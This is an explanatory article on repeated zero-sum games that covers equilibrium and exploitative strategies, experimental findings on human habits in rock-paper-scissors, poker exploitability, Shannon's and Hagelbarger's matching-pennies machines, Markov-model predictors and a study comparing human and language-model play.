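# Algorithms that exploit predictable human play in repeated games

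## Equilibrium play and exploitative play in repeated games

Algorithms that exploit predictable play learn patterns in an opponent's past choices and pick moves that take advantage of them. They work in repeated games, in which the same players play one game many times and see the earlier results. Most of the games researchers use are also zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side wins, the other loses. Examples include rock-paper-scissors, penny-matching and two-player poker.

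A program can play a repeated game exploitatively, estimating how its particular opponent behaves and adjusting its moves to profit. Or it can play an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average and which does not depend on who the opponent is. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus, point out that the first programs to reach superhuman strength in checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all approximated an equilibrium rather than looking for weaknesses in their opponents. Exploitative play can win far more against a weak player, but it also exposes the program to losses that equilibrium play rules out. Two children's games show how large those losses can be.

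### Rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies

The table gives the row player's payoff for one round of rock-paper-scissors. The column player receives the same number with the sign reversed.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Matching pennies is simpler still. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins if the coins match and Odd wins if they differ. These are Even's payoffs:

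| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1 | +1 |

Anyone who always makes the same choice in either game will lose every round once the other side notices, so players do better to randomise. A mixed strategy picks moves at random with set probabilities, such as rock half the time and paper half the time. A pure strategy always picks the same move in the same situation. When chance is involved, the relevant payoff is the expected payoff, which is the average over many rounds.

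Suppose an opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Each of the three possible replies then has an expected payoff per round:

- Rock: 0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × (+1) = 0
- Paper: 0.50 × (+1) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = +0.25
- Scissors: 0.50 × (−1) + 0.25 × (+1) + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25

Paper earns the most, so "always paper" is the best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. No mixture can earn more, because a mixture earns a weighted average of the three moves' payoffs. Uniform random play, which chooses each move with probability 1/3, earns their plain average, 0.

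Always-paper gains 0.25 per round only while the opponent keeps favouring rock. If the opponent switches to scissors, always-paper loses 1 per round, so each such round cancels the expected profit of four earlier ones. Let *q* be the probability that the opponent has already switched to scissors permanently. Always-paper then earns 0.25(1 − *q*) − *q* per round in expectation, which is positive only when *q* is below 0.2. A program that estimates *q* to be above 0.2 should prefer uniform play to always-paper, even if the opponent has favoured rock in every sample so far.

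### The equilibrium guarantee

Players are in a Nash equilibrium when each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. If *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected payoff, σᵢ\* is that player's equilibrium strategy and σ₋ᵢ\* is the others' equilibrium strategies, then *u*ᵢ(σᵢ\*, σ₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ\*) for every alternative σᵢ.

In matching pennies, if Odd shows heads with probability *q*, Even earns an average of 2*q* − 1 by showing heads and 1 − 2*q* by showing tails. Whenever *q* differs from one half, one of these payoffs is positive, so Even can profit. Odd can prevent this only by showing heads exactly half the time. The same reasoning applies to Even, so in the only equilibrium both players show heads with probability one half. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each move with probability one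 third.

In two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium strategy has a further property, which rests on John von Neumann's minimax theorem. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, give it in this form, with σ for the player's strategy and τ for the opponent's:

max over σ of [min over τ of *u*(σ, τ)] = min over τ of [max over σ of *u*(σ, τ)] = *v*

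The left side is the most a player can secure against an opponent who makes the most damaging reply. The middle expression is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold a player who makes the best reply. Both equal *v*, the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy secures at least *v* in expectation, whatever the opponent does, because the opponent cannot gain by deviating from equilibrium, and in a zero-sum game the player loses only what the opponent gains.

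The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the whole strategy. Someone who knows that a program plays each move with probability one third still cannot tell which move comes next. But the guarantee concerns averages, so an equilibrium player can lose a round or a long session to bad luck. Also, *v* is not always zero. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game that the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised as a model of real poker, the player who acts first loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand when both sides play perfectly. If the players take turns going first, the second player's advantage cancels out and an equilibrium player at least breaks even on average.

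### Exploitability

A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses to its worst-case opponent than an equilibrium strategy would:

exploitability(σ) = *v* − min over τ of *u*(σ, τ)

In rock-paper-scissors, *v* is 0. Uniform play earns 0 against every strategy, so its exploitability is 0. The opponent who plays 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors loses 0.25 per round to always-paper and has exploitability 0.25. Always-paper loses 1 per round to always-scissors, so its exploitability is 1, four times that of the opponent it exploits. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) point out in *StratFormer* that a best response earns the most against a known opponent but can become highly exploitable when the model of that opponent is wrong.

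In a repeated game, the program has to build its model of the opponent from the play it has seen. The simplest method is to count how often the opponent has made each move. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) gives the example of an opponent who has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. The natural estimate is a mixed strategy with probabilities 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15, and the best response to it is scissors, which would earn an average of 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 per round.

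Counting an opponent's moves assumes that their probabilities stay fixed and that each choice is independent of earlier ones. Ganzfried's counterexample is a player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order. Each move makes up a third of the total, as in equilibrium play, so a program that only counts finds nothing to exploit. A program that detected the cycle would win every round. Equilibrium play over many rounds therefore requires both the right frequencies and choices that carry no information about the next one.

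The opponent may also be observing the program's play. Brown and Sandholm describe the obvious plan of starting with equilibrium play and shifting towards exploitation as evidence comes in, but they note that the opponent can change strategy at any moment and that, outside small games, existing methods needed too many observations to match what skilled people do. Some compromises limit how much a program can lose by exploiting, but they usually reduce its gains as well.

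### Why equilibrium play wins money at poker

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses uniformly at random breaks even on average against any opponent, because each move the opponent could make wins a third of the time, loses a third and ties a third. An opponent who plays rock a thousand times in a row therefore does as well on average as an expert would.

In poker, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, some choices are bad against an equilibrium strategy. Kuhn poker uses a deck of a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and either may then bet one more chip. A player who holds the jack and faces a bet is certain to lose at showdown. Folding loses the one chip already in the pot and calling loses two, so a player who calls gives an equilibrium player an extra chip, even if the equilibrium player has not studied the opponent. Jeary and Turrini call opponent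 strategies that are not a best response to some equilibrium strategy "gift strategies", a term from earlier work by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm.

Some errors in poker lose nothing against an equilibrium strategy. In Kuhn poker, for example, the second player may hold the queen and face a bet. In an equilibrium where the first player sometimes bluffs, that bet comes from a king three times as often as from a jack. Calling therefore wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips the rest, for an average loss of one chip, the same as folding. The second player's equilibrium strategy is to call a third of the time, but a player who always calls loses no more against an equilibrium opponent. An exploitative opponent would notice the constant calling and profit by betting every king and never bluffing with the jack. The case for exploitation in two-player games rests largely on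 such errors and on the larger sums that a tailored strategy can win from ordinary blunders.

### Texas hold'em and how researchers score it

Most of the large-scale work on poker uses Texas hold'em. The supplement to Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, a paper on a program that beat professional players, sets out the two-player version, which players call heads-up. A hand begins with two forced bets. The dealer pays the smaller one, called the small blind, and the opponent pays the big blind, which is double that amount. Each player receives two private cards that the other cannot see. Four rounds of betting follow:

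1. the pre-flop, before any shared cards appear;
2. the flop, after three public cards land face up on the table;
3. the turn, after a fourth public card;
4. the river, after a fifth.

On their turn, a player may fold (give up the hand and the chips already in the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise (match it and bet more). If there is no bet to match, the player may also check (pass without betting). If nobody folds, the players show their cards after the river, and the best five-card hand made from a player's own two cards and the five public ones wins the pot. The players then swap the dealer's role and start again. Six-player hold'em uses the same cards and the same four rounds, but two of the six players post the blinds, and this duty moves around the table.

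In limit hold'em, every bet has a fixed size, and the heads-up game has just under 10¹⁴ decision points. In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any whole number of chips from a small minimum up to all they have, and the number of decision points exceeds 10¹⁶⁰. Researchers often reset both players' chips after each hand, typically to 200 big blinds, so that every hand is a repetition of the same game.

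Poker stakes vary, so researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, the average of 1,000 in the big blind and 500 in the small blind. A professional aims to win at least 50 mbb from an opponent, which is five cents a hand when the big blind is one dollar. Poker players usually measure win rates in big blinds per hundred hands, and one big blind per hundred hands equals 10 mbb.

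In short matches, luck outweighs margins of this size. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb over 80,000 hands, and Moravčík and colleagues warn that even a match that long may not separate players of clearly different skill. In their own study, the professional Martin Sturc beat DeepStack by 515 mbb over 3,000 hands. After a statistical correction for the luck of the cards, the estimate put DeepStack ahead by 70 mbb, with a margin of error of 119 mbb. Uncorrected win rates from a few thousand hands therefore deserve little weight.

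Exploitability in poker is also measured in mbb, and it can differ greatly from a program's results in actual play. A computer can calculate it exactly in small games; *AlphaExploitem* (2026) gives the examples of Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, a six-card game with two betting rounds. Heads-up no-limit hold'em is too large for this because the exact calculation has to pass through the whole tree of possible hands, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains. Researchers instead find a lower bound by giving a simple attacking program full access to the other program's action probabilities and recording how much the attacker wins.

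Moravčík and colleagues tested two leading competition poker programs, Slumbot and Act1, against an attacker that could read their probabilities. The programs had finished within 20 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) of each other in direct play. The attacker won up to 4,020 mbb per hand from Slumbot and up to 3,302 from Act1, whereas the programs would have lost only 750 by folding every hand. The same attacker lost money to DeepStack, which may still have weaknesses that a cleverer search would find. Human opponents can't read a program's probabilities, so these figures are a worst case that they would struggle to reach. Still, the results show that a strong record against ordinary opponents is poor evidence that a strategy is close to equilibrium.

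### Three or more players

The equilibrium guarantee depends on having only one opponent, because whatever that opponent loses through mistakes then goes to the equilibrium player. In a three-player game, a choice by one opponent can move money from the equilibrium player to the other opponent. Three-player Kuhn poker, for example, has a known family of equilibria in which the second player can shift winnings between the other two without reducing its own, and all three players remain in equilibrium.

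Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to illustrate a second problem. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player separately computes an equilibrium and takes a position from it, the resulting positions will probably not be evenly spaced, and so will not form an equilibrium. This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because equilibrium strategies that the players choose separately always form an equilibrium together.

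In *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sun (2016) conclude that Nash equilibrium has no compelling theoretical justification outside two-player zero-sum games, and they treat learning to exploit opponents as perhaps the more important problem. Brown and Sandholm gave up on any particular theoretical solution as the goal for Pluribus, their six-player poker program, and judged it by whether it consistently beat elite professionals.

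## The patterns in human play

A player in rock-paper-scissors can be predictable in three ways:

- They may choose some moves more often than others, as someone who favours rock does.
- Their next move may depend on their own earlier moves. Ganzfried's player who cycles through the three moves in order is an extreme case.
- Their next move may depend on the last outcome. The best-known habit of this sort is win-stay, lose-shift, which means repeating a move after a win and changing it after a loss.

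A player who changes moves can either upgrade or downgrade. Upgrading means switching to the move that beats the one just played: rock to paper, paper to scissors, or scissors to rock. Downgrading means switching to the move that the last one beats: rock to scissors, scissors to paper, or paper to rock.

### Move frequencies

On average, people playing rock-paper-scissors choose each move about a third of the time. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) divided 360 students at Zhejiang University in China into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds for money, and a computer re-paired its members at random before every round. A loss paid nothing, a tie paid 1 point, and a win paid 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100 points, depending on the group. In the 59 groups they analysed, the average player chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33%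 and scissors 32%.

Against those averages, a player who always chose paper would have about 12 more wins than losses over 300 rounds. This advantage would be hard to notice, because two players choosing at random finish about 11 wins apart over as many rounds by luck alone. The slight preference for rock may also not hold for people in general. Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, found almost the same percentages among 31 people but could not rule out chance. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* notes that studies disagree about this preference.

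Individuals vary much more than the average suggests. One of the Zhejiang students chose rock 68% of the time, and another only 11%. Always playing paper against the first student would have earned at least 0.36 per round.

The students also tended to repeat their last move, especially when a win paid barely more than a tie. Uneven move frequencies may explain part of this. Someone who picks rock 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each, regardless of earlier rounds, repeats a move in 44% of rounds (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04), compared with a third for someone who picks all three equally often. To show that earlier moves matter, a researcher has to compare how often a player repeats with the rate that player's own move frequencies would produce.

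### Reactions to the last outcome

Wang, Xu and Zhou found clearer evidence that players reacted to results. Winners were considerably more likely to repeat their move than to shift in either direction. Losers were most likely to downgrade, except in the groups where a win paid only 1.1 points. Downgrading after a loss wins if the opponent repeats. For example, a player whose rock has just lost to paper moves to scissors, which beats paper.

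An opponent who expects these habits can exploit both. After losing to paper, they should play scissors, because the winner will probably repeat paper. After winning with paper, they should play rock, because the loser will probably switch to scissors.

The habits also explained a slow rotation in the groups' play. A group would drift from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then to scissors and back to rock, with each cycle taking 32 to 56 rounds on average. Wang, Xu and Zhou measured how often players stayed, upgraded or downgraded after each outcome, and a model that used only these probabilities closely predicted the speed of the rotation. A rival model, in which players considered only their own last move, predicted almost no rotation. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), a review, cautions that the successful model describes behaviour without explaining it, and that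 the habits could result from an underlying learning process.

In that model each player chooses every move exactly a third of the time, as in equilibrium play, but is still predictable. Suppose a player repeats their move with probability 0.5 after a win, downgrades with probability 0.5 after a loss, and chooses at random after a tie. After a win or a loss, the other two moves each have probability 0.25. None of these rules favours rock, paper or scissors, so the player uses each equally often in the long run.

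As with the cycling player, counting moves doesn't help predict the next one. But a program given the player's rules can counter the most likely move after every win or loss. In those rounds it wins half the time, loses a quarter and ties a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. It gains nothing in rounds that follow a tie, and ties make up 3 in 11 rounds. Its overall gain is therefore 0.25 × 8/11, or about 0.18 per round, which is some 55 more wins than losses over 300 rounds.

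Wang, Xu and Zhou also calculated that when wins pay a great deal, carefully chosen reactions could earn everyone in a group about 10% more than equilibrium play. The gain comes from tying less often, not from outwitting opponents, because a decided round then pays the two players more in total than a tie does. When a win pays exactly 2 points, every round pays the pair the same total and the gain disappears.

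Dyson and colleagues looked for similar reactions in people who played 225 rounds against a computer that chose at random. After a loss, participants were more likely to change their move than to repeat it. After a tie, they tended to upgrade. After a win, they repeated slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also tended to follow one upgrade with another, and one downgrade with another.

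Because the computer chose at random, no habit could help or hurt these participants, and they earned nothing extra for winning. Dyson and colleagues therefore consider the experiment a conservative test. They also noticed that people tended to play rock after the computer had played scissors, a simpler rule that fits much of the data. Staying with rock after a win, downgrading from paper after a loss and upgrading from scissors after a tie all follow this rule. A program that tracks outcomes and a program that tracks its own last move might therefore detect the same habit in different forms.

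The two halves of win-stay, lose-shift also seem to be separate habits. Forder and Dyson (2016) changed the value of winning and losing in *Behavioural and neural modulation of win-stay but not lose-shift strategies*. People adjusted how often they stayed after a win, but their decisions after a loss hardly changed and were faster than those after a win.

### Pairs who play each other throughout

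Players in the Zhejiang experiment met a new opponent each round and had little chance to learn about any of them. In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, Brockbank and Vul (2020) kept the same two people together for 300 rounds. They analysed 58 pairs of college students, who received 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Random play would have left the partners 11.3 wins apart on average. The actual gap averaged 19.26, and it remained significantly larger than chance after the researchers removed the most lopsided 30% of pairs.

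Some people were therefore exploiting their partners. Brockbank and Vul conclude that these winners probably relied on stable tendencies, such as a partner's favourite move, because they found very little sign of winning streaks. If the winners had been spotting temporary patterns, their wins would have come in streaks that ended when the partner noticed.

The researchers then calculated how many wins an ideal opponent could have gained by tracking one habit at a time. Tracking only overall move frequencies would have produced a larger gap than the one they observed. Tracking a player's own last move would have gained more wins than tracking the partner's last move, and tracking the last outcome would have gained more than either. The most exploitable habit combined the last outcome with the last change of move. For example, a player who had just upgraded and won might be especially likely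 to upgrade again.

Estimates like these are too high on average, because any 300 rounds contain chance patterns that would not recur in the next 300. Even for a perfectly random player, the same calculation would suggest an average gain of about 15 wins from overall frequencies, 25 from dividing the rounds into three situations and 44 from dividing them into nine. Comparisons between habits are safer when the number of situations is equal. The last move and the last outcome each divide the rounds into three, so this bias does not explain why the outcome matters more. The combination of outcome and change also ranks first among habits that divide the rounds into nine.

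### Group averages and individual players

An average can show that players tend to repeat a winning move, but not how many of them do so. In *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play*, Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021) tested players individually and found that win-stay, lose-shift did not describe most of them.

In their first experiment, pairs of people recruited online played 100 rounds. After exclusions, 45 pairs remained. The researchers excluded players for repeating a move too often, among other reasons, so the sample lacks some of the most predictable players. They changed the payoffs so that playing each move equally often was no longer the equilibrium. Rock earned 4 points for beating scissors, any other win earned 3, and a tie earned 2. The two players' points always summed to 4. The equilibrium strategy is then to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each.

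The participants, who had to discover the payoffs as they played, still chose each move about a third of the time. In this game that was a mistake, because always choosing rock against someone who plays that way earns an average of (2 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.33 points per round, compared with 2 in equilibrium.

Only 36 of the 90 participants showed a statistically detectable link between the outcome of one round and their next move, though chance alone would produce just four or five. Broadly, some of these 36 repeated their move after a win and changed it after a loss, while others did the opposite. A test on 100 rounds can easily miss a weak habit, so the remaining 54 may have had one too, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that they played independently of the outcome. *Paper-Rock-Scissors*, an earlier report by the same researchers on a two-player experiment of this kind, also describes very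 varied behaviour and found no evidence of the cycling that others had reported.

Few of these players exploited their partners. The gap within pairs averaged 7.5 wins, when random play over 100 rounds would produce about 6.5.

Opposite habits can cancel out in an average. Suppose half of a group repeats a winning move two-thirds of the time and shifts in each direction a sixth of the time. The other half never repeats a winning move and shifts in each direction half the time. The group as a whole repeats winning moves a third of the time, as it would in random play.

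When a player from this group has just won with rock, paper, the counter to a repeated rock, gains an average of 0.5 against the first half of the group. It loses an average of 0.5 against the second half, whose next move is either paper, which ties, or scissors, which wins. The correct reply to the second half is scissors, which gains an average of 0.5. A program that relied on the group average would have no basis for preferring one move over another, and a program built on the assumption that everyone follows win-stay would lose as much to one half of the group as it won from the other.

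A program therefore has to learn about each person from little data. If it divides 300 rounds into nine situations, it has about 33 observations of each. An estimated probability of one third then has a typical error of about 8 percentage points, which could hide a modest habit or suggest a false one. Data from earlier players can supply a first guess, but the program must be able to abandon it if the player behaves differently. The programs that use these patterns differ mainly in how they manage this trade-off.

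A player's habits can also depend on the opponent. In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues had 196 people each play one of two computer programs. One program's rule was to stay after a win and upgrade after a loss, and the other's was to downgrade after a win and stay after a loss. Each followed its rule 80% of the time and chose at random after a tie. Over 100 rounds, someone who knew the rule could have won about 61 more than they lost.

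People averaged 4.7 more wins than losses against the first program and 19.1 against the second. The second was easier to beat because it usually repeated a losing move. Someone who had just beaten its rock with paper only had to play paper again, and participants did tend to stay after winning. They did not discover that they should upgrade after losing. The paper's results and discussion are inconsistent about whether people mostly stayed or changed after losing to the first program. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people noticed when a program repeated a move more readily than they noticed the direction in which it changed.

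### Why people do not play at random

One reason is mental effort. Dyson and colleagues point out that playing three moves equally often over hundreds of rounds requires a player to remember and count them. Win-stay, lose-shift requires remembering only the last result.

People also misjudge what randomness looks like. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1985 paper by Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky that connected the belief in basketball players' hot streaks to a misperception of random sequences. Someone who thinks a run of identical moves looks suspicious will end it too soon, although a random player repeats the last move a third of the time. This could explain why Dyson and colleagues' participants changed moves so often after losses and ties, but not why the Zhejiang students repeated their moves too often.

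Brockbank and Vul cite 1994 experiments by David Budescu and Amnon Rapoport in which people's attempts at randomness had characteristic patterns even in competitive games, where being predictable is a disadvantage.

People often try to outwit their opponents rather than play randomly, as Brockbank and Vul (2024) observe in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*. Their moves then depend on what the opponent has done, so anyone who knows the history of the game can try to predict them. A model by Robert West and Christian Lebiere, which Zhang and colleagues describe, chooses its move based on the opponent's last two moves, and its play closely resembled that of human participants.

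Practice seems to improve people's predictions of others. Zhang and colleagues report that Dimitris Batzilis and co-authors analysed a large set of online games in 2019 and found that experienced players made better use of their opponents' past moves and won more often. An experienced player could become good at predicting opponents while remaining poor at hiding their own patterns.

### A comparison with language models

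Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used a computer search to describe how people play and compared the result with descriptions of how four language models play. The human data came from Brockbank and Vul's 2024 study, in which 411 people each played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs. Seven of the programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time. The other eight counted patterns in the player's moves, predicted the next move and played its counter.

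In late 2025 the team had each language model play 20 games of 300 rounds against every program. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 won more often than people. These models found the fixed rules sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates. Against the most complex fixed rule, neither people nor models did much better than chance. Against the two hardest pattern-counting programs, people won less than a third of their rounds, so the programs were exploiting them. The three stronger models stayed slightly above a third. OpenAI's smaller GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate against the fixed rules fell as games went on.

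To describe the play behind these results, Caroline Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and revises computer programs. The search went as follows:

1. It began with a short program that gave rock, paper and scissors equal probability.
2. A language model received an existing program, along with some others and their scores, and proposed changes.
3. The system adjusted the new program's numerical settings to fit the recorded games. It then scored the program on how well it predicted moves in games outside the fitting data and on how easy its code was to understand.
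4. After many repetitions, the researchers chose the simplest program whose predictions were nearly as good as the best.

The researchers searched separately for programs that predict the moves of people and of each language model. The best program for people predicted their moves about as well as a neural network did and, unlike the network, was readable. The simpler versions they chose for comparison all had two main parts. One part learned how well each move had worked. The other estimated the opponent's next move and favoured the counter to it.

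| Feature of the program | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | GPT 5.1 | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move depends on | both players' last moves | both players' last moves | both players' last moves | nothing else |
| Prediction of the opponent uses | overall move frequencies | the opponent's last move | the opponent's last two moves | overall move frequencies |
| Learns from moves it did not choose | no | yes | yes | yes |
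| Tends to repeat its own last move | yes | yes | no | yes |

The program for people could produce habits such as win-stay, because a move that has just won gains value in the situation where it won. It is also one version of the learning process that the 2019 review suggested as a possible cause of such habits. People and the stronger language models differed mainly in how they predicted the opponent. A player who tracks only how often an opponent plays each move cannot detect that the opponent usually plays paper after rock, and the researchers suggest that this limitation explains why the stronger models won more. None of the programs allowed for an opponent who was also predicting the player, which is consistent with the difficulty that both people and models had against the pattern-counting programs.

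The models had an advantage in the comparison because they received a written record of every earlier round before each move, whereas people saw each result as it happened and had to remember it. Some of the difference may therefore reflect memory more than strategic skill. The researchers present the programs as hypotheses that fit the data and do not claim that people or models make decisions this way.

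Most participants had played only one game, so the team fitted a single set of numbers to all of them. The result describes an average person, and the team expects expert players to predict their opponents in more sophisticated ways. An average can also miss large differences between players, such as those between Zhang and colleagues' opposite groups.

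## Predicting the next move from past moves

The simplest programs that exploit human habits keep a table of what the player did in each situation and predict that the player will do the same when the situation recurs. Two researchers at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, built machines of this kind in the 1950s to play matching pennies.

### Shannon's machine

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described his design in a 1953 memo, "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". According to the rules quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the player moves a lever left or right, and the machine wins the round if it has predicted the direction. This is matching pennies with the machine playing Even.

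Shannon said his machine's method was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's than to von Neumann's, according to *Electronic mind reader* (2009), a blog post about the memo. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins all the marbles in his school at this game by judging how clever each opponent is. Von Neumann's method is to choose at random with equilibrium probabilities.

The machine sorts the player's recent history by three facts: whether the player won or lost the play before last, whether they then repeated or changed their choice, and whether they won or lost the last play. This gives eight situations. For each one, the machine stores what the player did next the last two times it occurred. If the player did the same thing both times, the machine predicts they will do it again. Otherwise, it chooses at random.

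The table shows what the machine's memory might hold partway through a game.

| Play before last | Player then | Last play | Last two responses | Machine's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won | repeated | won | repeat, repeat | repeat |
| Won | repeated | lost | change, change | change |
| Won | changed | won | repeat, change | none (random) |
| Won | changed | lost | change, repeat | none (random) |
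| Lost | repeated | won | repeat, repeat | repeat |
| Lost | repeated | lost | change, change | change |
| Lost | changed | won | change, repeat | none (random) |
| Lost | changed | lost | repeat, repeat | repeat |

If the player has just won with left and then lost with left, the situation matches the second row. The player switched both times before, so the machine predicts a switch to right. If the player strictly followed win-stay, lose-shift, the machine would predict every move correctly once each situation had come up twice.

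Two plays of matching pennies can go 16 ways, because each play has four possible pairs of choices. Shannon's machine tracks only eight situations because it records whether the player switched sides but not which side they chose. The machine therefore misses some habits. For example, someone who chooses left 70% of the time, regardless of past plays, repeats their previous choice 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09). Always predicting left would succeed 70% of the time, but the machine can detect only the weaker tendency to repeat.

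Accounts of how the machine did against people are mostly anecdotal. The science writer William Poundstone says in Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) that Shannon was the only person tested who could beat it. He probably means beat it reliably, since anyone choosing at random would win about half of their matches. PRI's *Today your lucky day guess again* (2014) traces his interest in the subject to stories he had heard about the machine.

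Duane Bailey, who wrote a playable version, reports that keeping the program's success rate below 50% is quite difficult. *Electronic mind reader* describes beating an online version for a while, then playing from a list of computer-generated random numbers, which held the program's success rate close to 50%, as random play should.

### SEER and the match between the two machines

Shannon had simplified an earlier machine by his colleague David Hagelbarger, who described it in a 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*. Hagelbarger saw it as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment, which he thought might be useful to the telephone industry because its customers' needs kept changing. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both machines in software from the original descriptions.

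SEER also has eight situations, but it defines them by its own wins, losses and changes of choice. In a game with two choices, both descriptions carry the same information. If SEER repeated its choice and won both plays, for example, the player must have repeated too. Breazu and colleagues call the descriptions the main difference between the machines, but the machines differ more in what they store and when they act on it.

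For each situation, SEER stores two things:

- A counter that runs from −3 to +3. SEER adds one each time repeating its own last choice would have won, and subtracts one each time changing would have won.
- Its results from the last two plays in that situation.

If SEER won both of those plays, it follows the counter. If it won one, it follows the counter with odds of three to one. If it lost both, it chooses at random.

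The limits on the counter reduce the effect of old plays on SEER's predictions, but Shannon's machine adapts faster when a player changes habits. Suppose the counter for one situation is at +3 when the player permanently reverses their habit there. SEER needs four plays in that situation before the counter favours the new habit, while Shannon's machine needs only two to adapt. SEER may switch to random choices sooner if it keeps losing.

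Shannon's machine also used about half as many relays, the electrical switches that served as memory, as Hagelbarger's. The Bell Labs researchers argued about the two designs, then connected them through a third machine that acted as umpire. Shannon's machine won by about 55 to 45 over several thousand plays, which Hagelbarger attributed to its "agility".

Breazu and colleagues tested this claim with ten simulated games of 200 plays each. SEER led three games after 50 plays, but Shannon's machine led all ten after 100 and won them all. The average score was 55.8 to 44.2 after 100 plays, close to Hagelbarger's figure, and 112.8 to 87.2 after 200.

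Shannon's machine won 1,128 of the 2,000 plays. Two evenly matched machines would typically each finish within about 22 wins of 1,000, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. Breazu and colleagues attribute SEER's early leads to a lack of data, which makes the first plays close to random. The result confirms that Shannon's simpler machine beats SEER, but not that it would win more plays against people than SEER would.

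### Markov models

Shannon's table is a compact example of a Markov model, which predicts the next move from a fixed number of preceding moves. That number is the model's order, *k*. A basic program for rock-paper-scissors works as follows:

1. It looks up the opponent's last *k* moves in the table.
2. It finds the move that has most often followed them.
3. It plays the move that beats the predicted one.
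4. When the opponent's real move appears, it adds one to the matching count.

Suppose the opponent has played rock, paper, rock, scissors, rock, paper, rock. With *k* = 1, the table holds these counts:

| Opponent's last move | Then rock | Then paper | Then scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last move was rock, which paper has followed twice and scissors once. The program therefore predicts paper and plays scissors.

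Other values of *k* give different results from the same seven moves. With *k* = 0, the program counts only overall frequencies. Rock has appeared four times, so the program predicts rock and plays paper. With *k* = 2, it looks for earlier cases of paper followed by rock and finds one. Scissors came next, so it predicts scissors and plays rock. With *k* = 4, the table gives no prediction because the last four moves have never occurred in that order before.

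A longer memory can catch patterns that a shorter one misses. For example, an opponent might repeat the cycle rock, rock, paper. With *k* = 1, rock is followed by rock half the time and by paper half the time. The program's best reply is paper in every round, which earns an average of 0.67. With *k* = 2, paper always follows two rocks and rock always follows any other pair, so the program wins every round.

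A table based on the opponent's moves alone has 3^*k* rows. Including the program's own moves increases this to 9^*k*, because each round then has nine possible outcomes. The next table shows how few observations each row would get from 300 rounds if all rows came up equally often.

| *k* | Rows, opponent's moves only | Observations per row | Rows, both players' moves | Observations per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
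| 1 | 3 | 100 | 9 | 33 |
| 2 | 9 | 33 | 81 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 27 | 11 | 729 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 81 | 3.7 | 6,561 | 0.05 |

Wolfram's *How to win at rock paper scissors* (2014) argues that a program with enough data needs only a table of both players' past moves, because it can learn from the data which player's history matters. For example, if the opponent ignores the program's moves, rows that differ only in those moves will end up with the same proportions of next moves. A 300-round match provides enough data for this only if the table covers very few past rounds.

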